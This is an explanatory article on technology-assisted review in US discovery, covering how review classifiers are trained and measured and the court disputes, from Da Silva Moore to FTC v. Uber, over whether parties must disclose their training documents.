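# Disputes over disclosing training examples in technology-assisted document review

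## What is technology-assisted review, and why does the other side have to rely on it?

Technology-assisted review (TAR), also called predictive coding, is a way of sorting a large document collection for a lawsuit. Lawyers read and label some of the documents, and software learns from those labels to rank or sort the rest. In the United States, lawyers use TAR mainly in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents that the other side asks for. The side that holds the documents, called the producing party, runs the software, and the side that asked for them, called the requesting party, sees only what the producing party hands over. Since 2012, parties have fought in court over how much of the process the requesting party may inspect, and above all over the training examples, the labeled documents from which the software learned.

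Much American litigation now depends on how well this sorting works. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) lists disputes over TAR in a discrimination suit against Chicago's fire department, Epic's antitrust case against Apple and a wage claim against Barnes & Noble. Companies seeking antitrust approval for a merger often have to follow a TAR protocol as well. Law firms have since added generative AI to the same work, and Quinn Emanuel's *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (2026) describes those tools as in regular use.

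### From the request to the production

Suppose a distributor sues a manufacturer in federal court for fixing prices. The case is governed by the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whose discovery provisions are in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*. Early on, the lawyers must meet and draft a discovery plan, including any issues about electronic documents. The distributor's lawyers then send a written request, say for all documents concerning the manufacturer's last price increase. A document that falls within the request is called responsive.

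The manufacturer's lawyers now decide whose files to search and for which dates, and often they keep only documents that contain certain search terms. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, point out that this narrowing excludes some relevant documents, and that it is hard to tell how many. Even among the documents that remain, irrelevant ones often outnumber relevant ones ten to one. Suppose 100,000 emails remain. The lawyers, with or without software, sort them into responsive and non-responsive, and check the responsive ones for privilege, which chiefly protects confidential communications between lawyer and client. They then hand over the responsive emails that are not privileged. Lawyers call this the production.

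The manufacturer does the searching because it has the emails and the distributor has no right to most of them. Nine in ten emails are irrelevant to the request, and some contain legal advice about the lawsuit. If the manufacturer produces a privileged email by mistake, it can demand the email back. The distributor's lawyers must then return or destroy it and may not use it while the privilege claim is unresolved. But they may already have read it, so producing parties work hard to avoid such mistakes.

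The distributor learns about only some of the documents the manufacturer held back. Under Rule 26(b)(5), a party that withholds a document as privileged must say so and describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim. That duty covers only documents the other side would otherwise be entitled to. The manufacturer doesn't have to describe an email it judged non-responsive, so if the software wrongly ranks a damaging email near the bottom, the distributor can't tell from the production that the email exists.

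### The rules behind the disputes

Rule 26(g) is one of four rules or principles that often come up in disputes over TAR. It requires a lawyer to sign every response to a discovery request. By signing, the lawyer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the response complies with the rules, serves no improper purpose and is not unreasonable. If a lawyer certifies wrongly and without substantial justification, the judge must impose a sanction. The lawyer does not certify that a search has found every responsive email, because the rule requires only a reasonable inquiry. The rule's "complete and correct" standard applies only to the disclosures that each side must make without being asked, such as lists of witnesses.

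Proportionality limits how hard a party must look for documents. Under Rule 26(b)(1), the judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the documents matter to the case, and whether the burden of finding them outweighs the likely benefit. A party can therefore admit that it hasn't found every responsive document and still argue that it may stop searching.

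The work-product rule protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. The other side can get it only by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and cannot obtain the equivalent without undue hardship. Even then, the judge must protect the lawyers' "mental impressions, conclusions, opinions, or legal theories" from disclosure. Producing parties invoke this protection for training examples, arguing that how a lawyer chooses and labels documents reveals how that lawyer sees the case.

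The fourth is a principle without the force of law. The Sedona Conference, a non-profit institute for legal research and education, publishes guidelines on electronic discovery that judges often cite. Principle 6 of *The Sedona Principles, Third Edition* (2018) leaves the choice of search methods and technologies to the producing party because it is "best situated" to make it. The commentary gives four grounds: parties are expected under the rules to conduct discovery without direction from the judge or the opponent; judges have endorsed the principle; the producing party usually pays for the search and bears the risk of sanctions; and large organisations have complicated record systems that outsiders do not understand.

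The Sedona Conference concludes from this that there should be no "discovery on discovery", meaning no inquiry into how the other side searched, unless the parties agree to it or the requesting party brings specific evidence of a material failure. The requesting party carries the burden of proof. Judges still apply this rule to newer software. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) reports that a federal court in Northern California relied on it when it rejected the demands plaintiffs made of LinkedIn.

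*Hyles v. New York City* (2016), summarised in The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023), shows how far courts defer to a party's choice of search method. The plaintiff wanted the city to use TAR, and the city preferred keyword searches. The judge agreed with the plaintiff that TAR is generally cheaper, more efficient and better, but refused to impose it because the test is whether the results are reasonable and proportional. The Sedona Conference did find three cases up to the end of 2022 in which judges ordered a party to use TAR, each after discovery had already gone badly, at least partly because of that party's conduct.

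### How the software learns

Review software learns in one of two broad ways, and the training examples matter differently in each. In one-time training, which vendors call TAR 1.0, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The producing party's lawyers put together a seed set, the first group of documents from which the software learns, and label each one responsive or non-responsive.
2. The software looks for features, such as words and combinations of words, that separate the two groups. More training rounds follow. In simple passive learning the lawyers pick the further documents themselves. In simple active learning (SAL) the software picks them, usually the ones about which it is least certain, and the lawyers label them.
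3. The lawyers decide when the software has learned enough. They usually judge this from a control set, a separate random sample that they have labelled by hand.
4. They set a cutoff. A generous cutoff catches more responsive documents and also more irrelevant ones for the lawyers to read.
5. The finished classifier sorts everything that is left. Lawyers generally read what it marks responsive before they produce it, and apart from samples they leave the rest unread.

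Continuous active learning (CAL), or TAR 2.0, has no separate training stage. The lawyers begin with a few examples, which an ordinary keyword search can find. The software ranks the whole collection, the lawyers read and label the documents at the top, and the software uses the new labels to rank the rest again. They repeat this until the top of the list holds almost no responsive documents. Grossman and Cormack, who developed the method and hold a trademark on its name, recommend stopping when the non-responsive documents read so far outnumber the responsive ones by more than 1,000. If the manufacturer's lawyers had found 8,000 responsive emails by then, they would have read about 17,000 out of 100,000.

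In one-time training, the seed set is part of a fixed body of examples that determines how the classifier treats every unread document, and a mistake in the seed set remains unless a later round corrects it. In continuous active learning, the seed set only starts the ranking, and every document the lawyers read becomes a training example. The requesting party therefore eventually receives the responsive, non-privileged training documents through ordinary production, but it never sees the ones the lawyers labelled non-responsive.

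### Four measures of a search

Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 emails are responsive. The manufacturer produces 12,000 emails, of which 8,000 are responsive. The other 88,000, which the process leaves out of the production, are called the null set, and 2,000 of them are responsive.

| Measure | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Richness | Share of all documents that are responsive | 10,000 of 100,000 = 10% |
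| Recall | Share of all responsive documents that the process found | 8,000 of 10,000 = 80% |
| Precision | Share of the documents marked responsive that really are | 8,000 of 12,000 = 67% |
| Elusion | Share of the null set that is responsive | 2,000 of 88,000 = 2.3% |

The requesting party cares most about recall. Low precision mostly wastes the time of the producing party's reviewers, or of the opponent who receives the irrelevant pages. Low elusion can make a poor search look thorough, so it means little without the richness. In this example, an elusion of 2.3% goes with a recall of 80%. But suppose a collection of the same size had only 2,000 responsive emails, and none of the 12,000 emails produced was responsive. All 2,000 would be among the 88,000 left behind, so elusion would again be 2.3%, but recall would be zero.

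In a real case nobody knows the true counts, so lawyers estimate them from random samples, with a margin of error. Lawyers also disagree about which documents are responsive. Grossman and Cormack cite research suggesting that if two competent reviewers each pick out 100 relevant documents from the same collection, only about 67 will appear on both lists. They therefore treat 65% recall at 65% precision, measured against an independent reviewer, as close to the best anyone can do. A requesting party that wants a guaranteed 80% recall may not be able to get it.

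A recall figure may also cover only one stage of the review. In *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, the producing party promised recall of at least 75% and later reported 81%, but that estimate covered only the software's selection. Lawyers then read the selected documents and produced the ones they thought responsive. Grossman and Cormack put the lawyers' recall at roughly 70%, which makes recall for the whole process about 57%.

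### The studies that persuaded judges

Judges accepted TAR largely because of two studies. In 2010, Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot reused a review that 225 lawyers had done for the Justice Department's inquiry into Verizon's purchase of MCI. Two new teams of people re-reviewed a sample of 5,000 documents, and two vendors ran their software on most of the collection of about two million. Measured against the original lawyers' decisions, recall was similar, at 49% and 54% for the human teams and 46% and 53% for the software. The software had higher precision, at 27% and 29% against 20% and 18% for the human teams.

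The second study came from Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack in 2011. They took results from a 2009 research exercise in which teams searched emails from the energy company Enron, and compared the two strongest TAR teams (Cormack led one of them) with the law students and professional reviewers who had labelled samples for the organisers. TAR averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, while the human reviewers averaged 59% and 32%, though the difference in recall was not statistically significant. The TAR teams had read about 2% of the collection. A New York judge relied on both studies in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the first published opinion to approve TAR. In 2015 the same court called a producing party's freedom to use it "black letter law".

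Later critics thought judges had read too much into this. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, who work for a law firm, a large corporate litigant and a consultancy, argue in *Humans Against the Machines* (2020) that the 2010 study graded everyone against an original review with the same human inconsistency the study had found, and that one vendor had seen a senior lawyer's rulings on disputed documents. They make two stronger points against the 2011 study. First, it kept only two of eleven teams, while average recall across all 24 TAR searches in the exercise was 41%, below the human reviewers' 59%. Second, the TAR teams had people remove the software's errors, so nobody can tell how much of the precision came from the software.

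These objections do not refute the claim that a well-run TAR review finds about as much as reading everything, at much lower cost. They refute only the stronger claim that TAR always beats human reading, which the 2011 study did not make. Keeling and colleagues use the technology in almost all their own cases. Grossman and Cormack later tested continuous active learning on some 400,000 emails from a Virginia governor's office, and also found no significant difference in recall between it and the state archivist who had originally sorted them. The studies are limited in another way for a requesting party, because every team in them was trying to do well and none had a reason to want a damaging email missed.

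### Who trains the classifier and who pays for its misses

The manufacturer has such a reason. Its lawyers decide whether a borderline email about prices counts as responsive, and the software applies that decision to thousands of emails that no one will read. The 2,000 emails it misses may include the ones that would have won the distributor's case, and missing them does the manufacturer no harm unless someone finds out. Guha and colleagues note that parties in discovery hid valuable documents or buried opponents in irrelevant ones long before TAR, and that legal scholars now disagree about whether software makes such abuse easier. The distributor could not tell deliberate mislabelling from an honest mistake.

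The risk of sanctions discourages lawyers from signing a response after a sham search. Defence lawyers, for their part, complain that plaintiffs demand transparency to drive up costs and obtain confidential material. That complaint has some merit, since a training set contains many documents that the requesting party has no right to see.

Still, the burden of proof falls on the side with less information. To get past the bar on discovery on discovery, the distributor must point to a specific failure, and it has only the emails it received and whatever turns up elsewhere. In the Barnes & Noble case, for example, the plaintiffs argued that several relevant documents had surfaced so late that the company could not have made a reasonable inquiry. A requesting party without such evidence has to ask to see the training before it can show that anything went wrong.

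## When did both sides take part in training the classifier?

From 2012, a few requesting parties saw the training examples, and some helped choose them. The producing party usually had a reason to agree, because at the start of that year no court had approved the software in a published opinion. A party that opened its training to the other side was more likely to win approval.

### What the defendant showed in Da Silva Moore

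In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, five women sued the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL. They alleged that MSL kept women in junior jobs and paid them less than men. MSL had about three million emails to search, and the plaintiffs had almost no documents of their own.

MSL wanted to use predictive coding software from Recommind. Andrew Peck, the magistrate judge supervising the pretrial stage, had published an article recommending the technology two months before he first met the parties. His opinion in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012) quotes him telling MSL's lawyers at that meeting, in December 2011, that if they used predictive coding, they would have to give the plaintiffs the seed set, including the documents marked non-responsive. This would let the plaintiffs object if MSL was training the software badly.

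By February 2012 MSL had agreed to disclose its training examples. Burns and Morton (2014), in *Technology-Assisted Review*, report that defendants in a later case called this a voluntary disclosure that no judge had ordered. That is true, but it leaves out that the judge had told MSL what he expected before MSL made its offer.

The plaintiffs objected to how MSL would use the software, though their own consultants called themselves "big proponents" of the software itself. In January 2012 MSL proposed to review and produce only the 40,000 top-ranked documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck called this a "pig in a poke", because nobody yet knew what MSL would leave out. The plaintiffs then submitted a protocol of their own. Peck rejected most of it, accepted most of MSL's, and told the two sides to write up his rulings as a joint document, to which the plaintiffs added a paragraph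 objecting to all of it.

Under the protocol, the work was to go like this:

1. MSL's lawyers label a random sample of 2,399 emails from the whole collection. A sample of that size estimates the share of relevant emails to within two percentage points, at 95% confidence.
2. They build the rest of the seed set, mostly from keyword searches. For MSL's own keywords they label the top fifty hits of each search. The plaintiffs also suggest keywords, and MSL labels 4,000 documents that those keywords find.
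3. The software learns from the seed set and suggests more documents. MSL's lawyers label at least 500 of them and run the software again. They do this for seven rounds, but may stop early if a round changes the number of documents predicted to be relevant by less than 5% and turns up no new highly relevant ones.
4. They label a second random sample of 2,399, drawn from the documents the software has rejected, to see what it missed.
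5. They read everything the software still marks as relevant and produce what is relevant and not privileged.

MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document its lawyers labelled in the samples, seed set and training rounds, relevant or not, along with the labels. If all seven rounds took place, that meant roughly 12,000 documents, or 0.4% of the collection, not counting the hits from MSL's own keywords. The plaintiffs would check the labels and raise any they thought wrong, and Peck would decide any disagreement the two sides couldn't settle.

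The plaintiffs did some of the labelling themselves. The parties had added two topics to the list after MSL finished the first random sample of 2,399 emails, so MSL let the plaintiffs label those emails for the new topics and agreed to feed their labels into the software. The plaintiffs did not see several thousand documents, mainly electronic periodicals and newsletters, that MSL had marked as irrelevant in bulk. MSL only had to explain to them how it had picked these out.

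The protocol kept MSL's privileged documents out of the exchange. The plaintiffs received the non-privileged irrelevant documents under a confidentiality agreement and had to return them when training ended, or within 60 days for the final sample. A separate "clawback" agreement covered documents that MSL handed over by mistake. The protocol also limited any loss of work-product protection to what it specifically required. Peck had suggested in his article that a producing party should have to reveal how it labelled a document but not its lawyers' reasons for the label.

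In return, MSL got judicial approval for a method that spared it a great deal of reading. A search for the word "training" alone had returned 165,208 hits. Peck gave five reasons for approving the software, including "the transparent process proposed by MSL", and wrote that this openness had made approval easier. He noted that some experienced lawyers thought so much openness unnecessary, and he didn't require it in future cases, but he "highly recommends" that lawyers at least be willing to discuss it.

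Peck did not approve MSL's spending limit because he thought a judge could hardly approve a stopping point before the software was trained and someone had checked the results. The protocol let MSL ask for relief if the last round returned more than 40,000 documents. The plaintiffs also wanted to search the emails of seven men whose jobs they meant to compare with their own. Peck sided with MSL and left the men out of the first phase, so the software would not search their emails in that phase, however openly MSL trained it.

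### Why the plaintiffs still objected

The plaintiffs took their objections to the district judge, Andrew Carter, who could overturn Peck's rulings only if they were clearly erroneous or contrary to law. They mainly complained about the result, which they could not judge from the training examples alone. In *Plaintiffs' Rule 72(a) Objection to the Magistrate's February 8, 2012 Discovery Rulings* (2012), they said the protocol lacked an agreed standard of relevance, a description of how MSL would calculate accuracy, and a pass mark.

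They asked what would happen if MSL's lawyers found 20 relevant emails in the final sample of 2,399. The protocol did not cover this. At that rate, the review would have missed about 25,000 relevant emails across the three million. If MSL had then produced only the 40,000 documents it first proposed, recall would have been at most about 62%, even if all of them were relevant.

Peck thought the question premature. To judge whether a miss rate was acceptable, he wanted to know how many relevant documents the process would produce, what it would cost, and what kinds of documents it had missed. Finding one "smoking gun" in the final sample might mean retraining the software, while finding several documents that added nothing to the case might not matter. The plaintiffs had defined relevance in their own requests, and they would see how MSL had labelled every email in the seed set.

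Peck was right that any number fixed in February 2012 would have been arbitrary. But the plaintiffs had reason to want one, because without it they would have to persuade a judge that the search was inadequate after MSL had already paid for the training, and MSL would naturally argue that more training cost too much.

MSL's reasons for its stopping rule gave the plaintiffs some grounds for worry. At the February hearing, MSL's side said of the 5% threshold, "That was a number that we picked. There is no science to it." The plaintiffs' expert pointed out that Recommind had suggested in its own patent reviewing 10 to 35% of a collection, or between 300,000 and a million documents in this case. MSL replied that it was not prepared to review a million documents at this stage and had worked out a cheaper process with its vendor. Peck accepted the seven rounds but warned that he might order more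 if the software's results had not stabilized by then. To ask for more rounds, the plaintiffs would need evidence that the results hadn't stabilized, and the documents from each round were the obvious place to find it.

The plaintiffs also argued that Peck should have tested the method as he would expert evidence, and complained that the vendors' experts had spoken at the hearings without being sworn in. Peck answered that the rules on expert evidence govern what a jury may hear at trial, and that whether an email is admissible depends on the email, not on how someone found it.

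In April 2012 Carter upheld the protocol, as K&L Gates' *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding, Denies Plaintiffs' Objections* describes. He said it was "speculative" to call the method unreliable at that stage, and promised that the plaintiffs would still get relevant information if it failed. One of his reasons for rejecting their objection was that they had won the right to take part under the protocol. The plaintiffs had also asked Peck to step aside from the case, according to the trade blog eDiscovery Daily. An appeals court denied a further petition in April 2013, according to ComplexDiscovery's list of case documents.

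### Access as the price of using the software

The Federal Housing Finance Agency sued JPMorgan Chase and other banks over mortgage-backed securities sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed mortgage companies. JPMorgan wanted to use predictive coding, and the agency objected. In July 2012, five months after Peck's opinion, Judge Denise Cote of the same New York court ruled from the bench that the bank could use it, but had to give the agency full access to the seed documents, both responsive and non-responsive, except privileged ones.

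The bargain was clearer here than in *Da Silva Moore*. The bank got a cheaper review over its opponent's objection, and the agency got to inspect the training examples, except for privileged material. The agency was also better equipped to read the seed documents and argue about the labels than the five individual plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore*, who had to pay for that work themselves, including their experts.

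The Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department makes a similar bargain with companies without involving a judge. Its model predictive coding agreement lets a company use TAR to answer the Department's demands for documents, and in return the Department can see non-responsive documents. This can save the company a great deal of manual review. Merging companies have a strong reason to accept, since they generally cannot close their deal until they have complied with the Department's demand. Federal merger law also gives them some protection by keeping what they submit confidential except in legal proceedings.

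The Department asks for more than a look at the documents. Guha and colleagues, who collected TAR protocols from some two dozen matters, note that under the model agreement a company may not use other analytics to shrink the collection before TAR begins. The company must also leave non-text documents out of TAR and train separately on foreign-language documents, with their own seed sets. The ban on shrinking the collection closes a gap that the *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs could not close by checking labels, because a damaging email that a company has already filtered out will not appear among the training examples.

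### Experts from both sides

In the cases discussed so far, the producing party's lawyers chose and labelled nearly all the examples, and the other side checked them afterwards. In at least two large product liability cases, the two sides trained the software together.

*In re Actos* combined claims against Takeda, the maker of the diabetes drug Actos, before a federal judge in Louisiana. Takeda and the plaintiffs' committee agreed on a TAR protocol and presented it to the court, according to the legal study service Quimbee's *In re Actos Products Liability Litigation*. Judge Rebecca Doherty issued it as an order on 27 July 2012. The parties would pick four key employees and draw a first sample from their email. Three experts would then train the software, which would give every document a relevance score. eDiscovery Daily's *Louisiana Order Dictates That the Parties Cooperate on Technology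 Assisted Review* (2012) stresses that both sides had to work together on the training and try to settle any dispute before going to the judge.

After the software had scored the documents, Takeda could still review them by hand for relevance, confidentiality and privilege before producing any. This review protected its secrets, but it also limited how much joint training could help the plaintiffs. When both sides train the software, neither can quietly train it to rank a certain kind of email low. But Takeda's lawyers could still withhold a high-ranking email as irrelevant without listing it. The random samples taken after scoring were meant to check quality, but a sample of low-ranked documents would not catch a high-ranked one that a lawyer had removed.

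In 2016 a federal court in Minnesota adopted a similar arrangement in *In re Bair Hugger*, a group of lawsuits over infections that the plaintiffs blamed on a device for warming surgical patients. Experts named by both parties built the seed set.

When both sides help train the classifier, the producing party runs less risk of having to start again than it would if it only disclosed the seed set later, because plaintiffs can hardly attack a seed set that their own expert helped to build. But the producing party also has to let the other side's experts see unproduced documents, so it relies even more on privilege screening and confidentiality terms. Choosing the examples jointly doesn't guarantee good ones, since both sides' experts can overlook the same kind of document. How much that matters depends on how far the seed set determines what the software finds, which researchers have tested.

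### One vendor for both sides

Only one judge is known for trying to have the same vendor handle both sides' documents. *EORHB v. HOA Holdings*, in Delaware's Court of Chancery, concerned indemnity claims after the sale of the Hooters restaurant chain. Bracewell's *Chancery Court Endorses Predictive Coding* (2012) notes that neither side had asked to use predictive coding. At the end of a hearing on other matters in October 2012, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster told them to use it or explain why they should not.

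He also wanted them to choose a single vendor to store both sides' documents. If they couldn't agree, each side could submit up to two names and he would pick one. K&L Gates' *Court Instructs Parties to Utilize Predictive Coding, Requires Show of Cause* (2012) reprints his remarks, in which he asked for a vendor able to "insure that no one can access the other side's information". He wanted to save the parties from "burning lots of hours with people reviewing", since indemnity claims can generate huge numbers of documents.

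Laster's plan came closer than any of the others to a single system serving two opponents, but it stopped well short of a shared classifier. Laster did not ask the two sides to agree on training examples or see each other's labels, and neither would have had access to the other's documents in the system. That protected both sides well, but each would have learned less about the other's training than the *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs learned about MSL's. A vendor working for both sides might have been able to run the same checks on both reviews, but Laster did not ask it to.

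Lawyers who represent companies disliked the idea. Writing for the law firm Orrick, Curtis and McKenna argued in *Delaware Chancellery Court Sua Sponte Orders Parties to Use Predictive Coding* that it ignored The Sedona Conference's Principle 6, on the producing party's choice of methods, as well as the money companies had spent on their own tools and the vendors they already worked with.

In May 2013 the two sides jointly asked to drop the plan, and Laster agreed. K&L Gates' *For Good Cause Shown, Plaintiffs No Longer Required to Utilize Predictive Coding* (2013) reprints the order. Under it, the defendants could hire the vendor Kroll Ontrack and use its software. The plaintiffs could review their documents by hand, because they expected to produce so few relevant ones that predictive coding would probably cost more than it was worth. The parties told Laster they saw no need to use the same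 platform. Neither side is recorded as saying it distrusted the shared vendor, but they had never asked for one and had little to gain from it with such unequal numbers of documents.

In *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, a later case between two mining companies, both sides also searched their own files for the other, using different software. Their protocol required them to disclose the non-responsive documents in their seed sets. Guha and colleagues observe that the companies had symmetric incentives because both were subject to discovery. A company that wanted to inspect its rival's irrelevant documents had to show its own, and if it was careless with what it saw, its rival could be equally careless in return. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* had nothing comparable to offer MSL, and neither do most people who sue a large company.

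## Can a court order a party to show its training examples?

The mining companies in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* had agreed to exchange training documents, so Judge Peck did not have to decide whether a producing party must reveal its seed set. When a producing party refuses, the requesting party has to point to a rule that gives the judge power to order disclosure. In *Winfield v. City of New York*, the federal magistrate judge Katharine Parker (2017) noted that courts are split on how much the producing party must reveal.

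Much depends on what the requesting party asks for. Judges have mostly refused to order a party to hand over its whole seed set, but at least two have ordered a party to hand over a random sample of the documents it labelled non-responsive. Requests for an explanation of how a party ran its software have had mixed results.

### The whole seed set

A much-cited refusal to order this disclosure came in *In re Biomet*, a group of lawsuits over hip implants. Biomet, the manufacturer, had cut 19.5 million documents to 2.9 million by searching for keywords and removing duplicates, and then applied predictive coding to what remained. The plaintiffs' committee wanted Biomet to start over and use predictive coding from the outset. Judge Robert Miller refused in April 2013, but encouraged Biomet to let the committee suggest more search terms. The committee then asked which documents had trained the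 software, because otherwise it could not tell what the search already covered.

Miller turned down that request too, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana's *In re Biomet* (2013). If the committee wanted the whole seed set, it was asking for irrelevant and privileged documents, which he thought it self-evidently had no right to see. If it only wanted to know which of the documents it already had were in the seed set, it was asking how Biomet had used them. Rule 26(b)(1), as it then stood, entitled the committee to learn only that relevant documents existed and where they were. The committee also cited The Sedona Conference's call for lawyers to cooperate in discovery, but Miller replied that Sedona could not expand a federal court's powers.

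The judge was unhappy with the result. Biomet had given no reason why identifying the documents would harm it, and he called its position "troubling". He warned that a judge may wonder what an uncooperative party is hiding, and that such doubts can affect discretionary decisions. He had no discretion to order disclosure here, so he could only urge Biomet to reconsider.

The committee had ended up arguing over the responsive half of the seed set, which could help it least. According to Biomet, the committee already had those documents, and a party that defines responsiveness too narrowly makes its mistakes among the documents it labels non-responsive. Miller dealt with the non-responsive half in two sentences, without asking whether an opponent might need to see some of those documents to check the labels. A Nebraska federal court took a similar view in *Aurora v. Aventine* (2015). It encouraged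 the parties to cooperate, but observed that the rules do not require a party to disclose information that is irrelevant to the claims and defences.

Producing parties also argue that a seed set is work product. In *Safeguarding the Seed Set* (2015), John Facciola, a retired federal magistrate judge, and Philip Favro, a lawyer who specialises in electronic discovery, based this argument on *Sporck v. Peil*, a 1985 appeals court decision. There, a lawyer had picked a few documents from a much larger production to prepare a witness. The court refused to make him reveal which ones, because his choice would show what he thought important. Facciola and Favro reasoned that disclosing training documents would reveal the same thing if a lawyer had used skill and judgment to choose them.

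The strength of this argument depends on who chose the documents. In simple passive learning, the lawyers choose them, and their selection may well show which events and people worry them. In other reviews, software or random sampling selects most of the documents, so the opponent learns mainly how the lawyers labelled them. Some judges have also declined to extend *Sporck* to search terms. In *Romero v. Allstate* (2010), a Pennsylvania federal court held that search terms relate to facts and are not work product.

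Judges who favour full disclosure often quote *Progressive Casualty Insurance Company v. Delaney* (2014), a dispute over whether an insurer's policies covered claims against the former managers of a failed bank. Magistrate Judge Peggy Leen of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada wrote that the few courts to approve technology-assisted review had required "full disclosure" of the technology, the process and the training documents. She cited *Da Silva Moore* and *In re Actos*. The producing party had agreed to be open in both cases, though in *Da Silva Moore* only after the judge had told it what he expected. Those cases therefore show more about what judges wanted than about what they could compel.

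Leen's own order was not about training documents. The two sides had agreed on search terms, which reduced 1.8 million documents to 565,000. Under their protocol, Progressive could produce all of these, or have people read them and produce only the responsive ones. It chose the second option and hired eight contract lawyers. After a month, it found that the job would take six to eight months and switched to predictive coding without asking the FDIC or the judge. One of its lawyers labelled 3,430 documents, and the software estimated that about 10% of the 565,000 were relevant.

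Leen refused to approve the switch. Progressive had not given the FDIC's experts the details they asked for, had not followed all of its vendor's recommended practices, and would not apply the software to the full 1.8 million documents. She ordered it to produce all 565,000 documents within two weeks, except those that a filter marked as probably privileged. By the software's estimate, about half a million of them were irrelevant. The FDIC had asked for this and took on the cost of reading the documents. Even if Progressive had been more open about the 3,430 training documents, Leen might still have refused, since she expected further disputes under either side's proposal.

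Other judges have since repeated her passage. Burkhardt (2019), in *Youngevity International, Corp. v. Smith et al*, quoted it as a statement of what courts typically require. In that dispute between two companies that sell through networks of distributors, one had asked for sanctions over a production of 4.2 million pages, which it described as 80% non-responsive, and Burkhardt recommended denying the request. Lasnik (2023), in *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*, then quoted the passage from her opinion in a privacy suit over Amazon's Alexa voice assistant. The plaintiffs had refused even to discuss TAR, and Lasnik let Amazon use it. No judge in this line of rulings ordered anyone to hand over training documents, although the passage describes full disclosure as usual.

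A judge can require disclosure of a whole seed set as a condition of using the software, as Judge Cote did with JPMorgan in 2012. That worked while parties thought they needed permission to use TAR, but courts soon treated the freedom to use it as settled, and *Hyles* left the choice of method to the producing party. A party that needs no permission has little reason to offer its training documents in exchange. In *Rio Tinto*, Judge Peck also warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review, because parties might then spend more on litigating its use than the software saved them. Courts do not ordinarily make a party that reviews by hand show its opponent the documents its reviewers rejected.

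Continuous active learning has further weakened the case for disclosing training examples. Passengers suing Uber over sexual assaults asked that both sides label a sample of documents and train the software on it. In *In re Uber* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused, agreeing with Uber's expert, Maura Grossman, that continuous active learning made this step unnecessary.

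The passengers did get a check on the finished review. Their reviewers could label every non-privileged document in Uber's validation sample without knowing how Uber had labelled it, and the court would settle any disagreement the parties could not. The sample would include documents that Uber had labelled non-responsive, so the court did order Uber to show its opponents irrelevant documents, but at the end of the review instead of the beginning. The court also declined Uber's request to write The Sedona Conference's Principle 6 into the protocol.

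### A random sample of the rejected documents

*Winfield* concerned New York City's lotteries for affordable apartments, some of which reserve half the apartments for people who already live in the district. Three African-American residents claimed that this preference kept neighbourhoods segregated. The City began by reading documents one by one. When the plaintiffs complained about the pace, Parker told it to use TAR. The City trained the software with a seed set of more than 7,200 documents, using documents it had already read and several further rounds of training. The plaintiffs suspected that the City's reviewers had defined responsiveness too narrowly and trained the software accordingly.

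They had evidence for this only because the City had mistakenly left the text readable when it replaced some supposedly non-responsive documents with placeholder pages. The plaintiffs considered five of these documents responsive. The City conceded that two of them were "arguably responsive", and it had used both in the first round of training. Parker also read 15 documents that the City had first withheld as privileged and then, when challenged, relabelled as non-responsive. She found nearly all of them responsive to some degree, though most were only marginally relevant.

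This did not persuade her that the software was faulty. She thought 20 disputed labels among 100,000 reviewed documents were too few to cast doubt on the whole process. She would not allow inquiries into how a party trains its software without good cause, such as gross negligence or a failure to produce specific documents that probably exist. The City had done nothing close to that. Even so, she ordered it to hand over 300 randomly selected non-privileged documents that it had marked non-responsive, and another 100 after a further search. Only the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts could see them. She cited the volume of documents, the low share that turned out to be responsive, and the examples of apparent human error. Her two rulings are consistent only if asking to see some rejected documents is different from asking how the other side ran its review.

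In *FTC v. Uber* (2026), a judge ordered a similar sample on weaker evidence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, alleges that Uber charged people for its Uber One subscription without their consent and failed to give them a simple way to cancel. Discovery had gone badly before the software became an issue. In March 2026 the agency complained that Uber had produced only 72 documents, and a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce many more (Atkins, 2026, *Uber Must Fork Over Internal Docs In FTC Subscription Fight*). In June a magistrate judge said Uber had been in "nonstop violation" of an April deadline for producing data (Law360, *Judge Pans Uber's 'Nonstop' Discovery Violation In FTC Fight*).

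Uber then produced about 18,000 documents from employees' files and said it was a quarter of the way through. The FTC worked out that the total would be about 72,000, which it called "shockingly low". Uber replied that its estimate had left out Slack messages and that the total would be nearer 156,000. They also disagreed about why only about 10% of the documents were being judged responsive. Uber said its broad search terms brought in many irrelevant documents, while the FTC suspected that Uber's reviewers were wrongly rejecting responsive ones.

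Progressive's software had estimated almost the same share of relevant documents, so a rate of 10% does not show who was right. In *Garner*, Amazon's reviewers read more than 1.8 million documents that matched the search terms and found 2,564 responsive ones, or about one in 700. Lasnik thought the plaintiffs' concern about this low rate might be valid, but saw no reason to blame the software.

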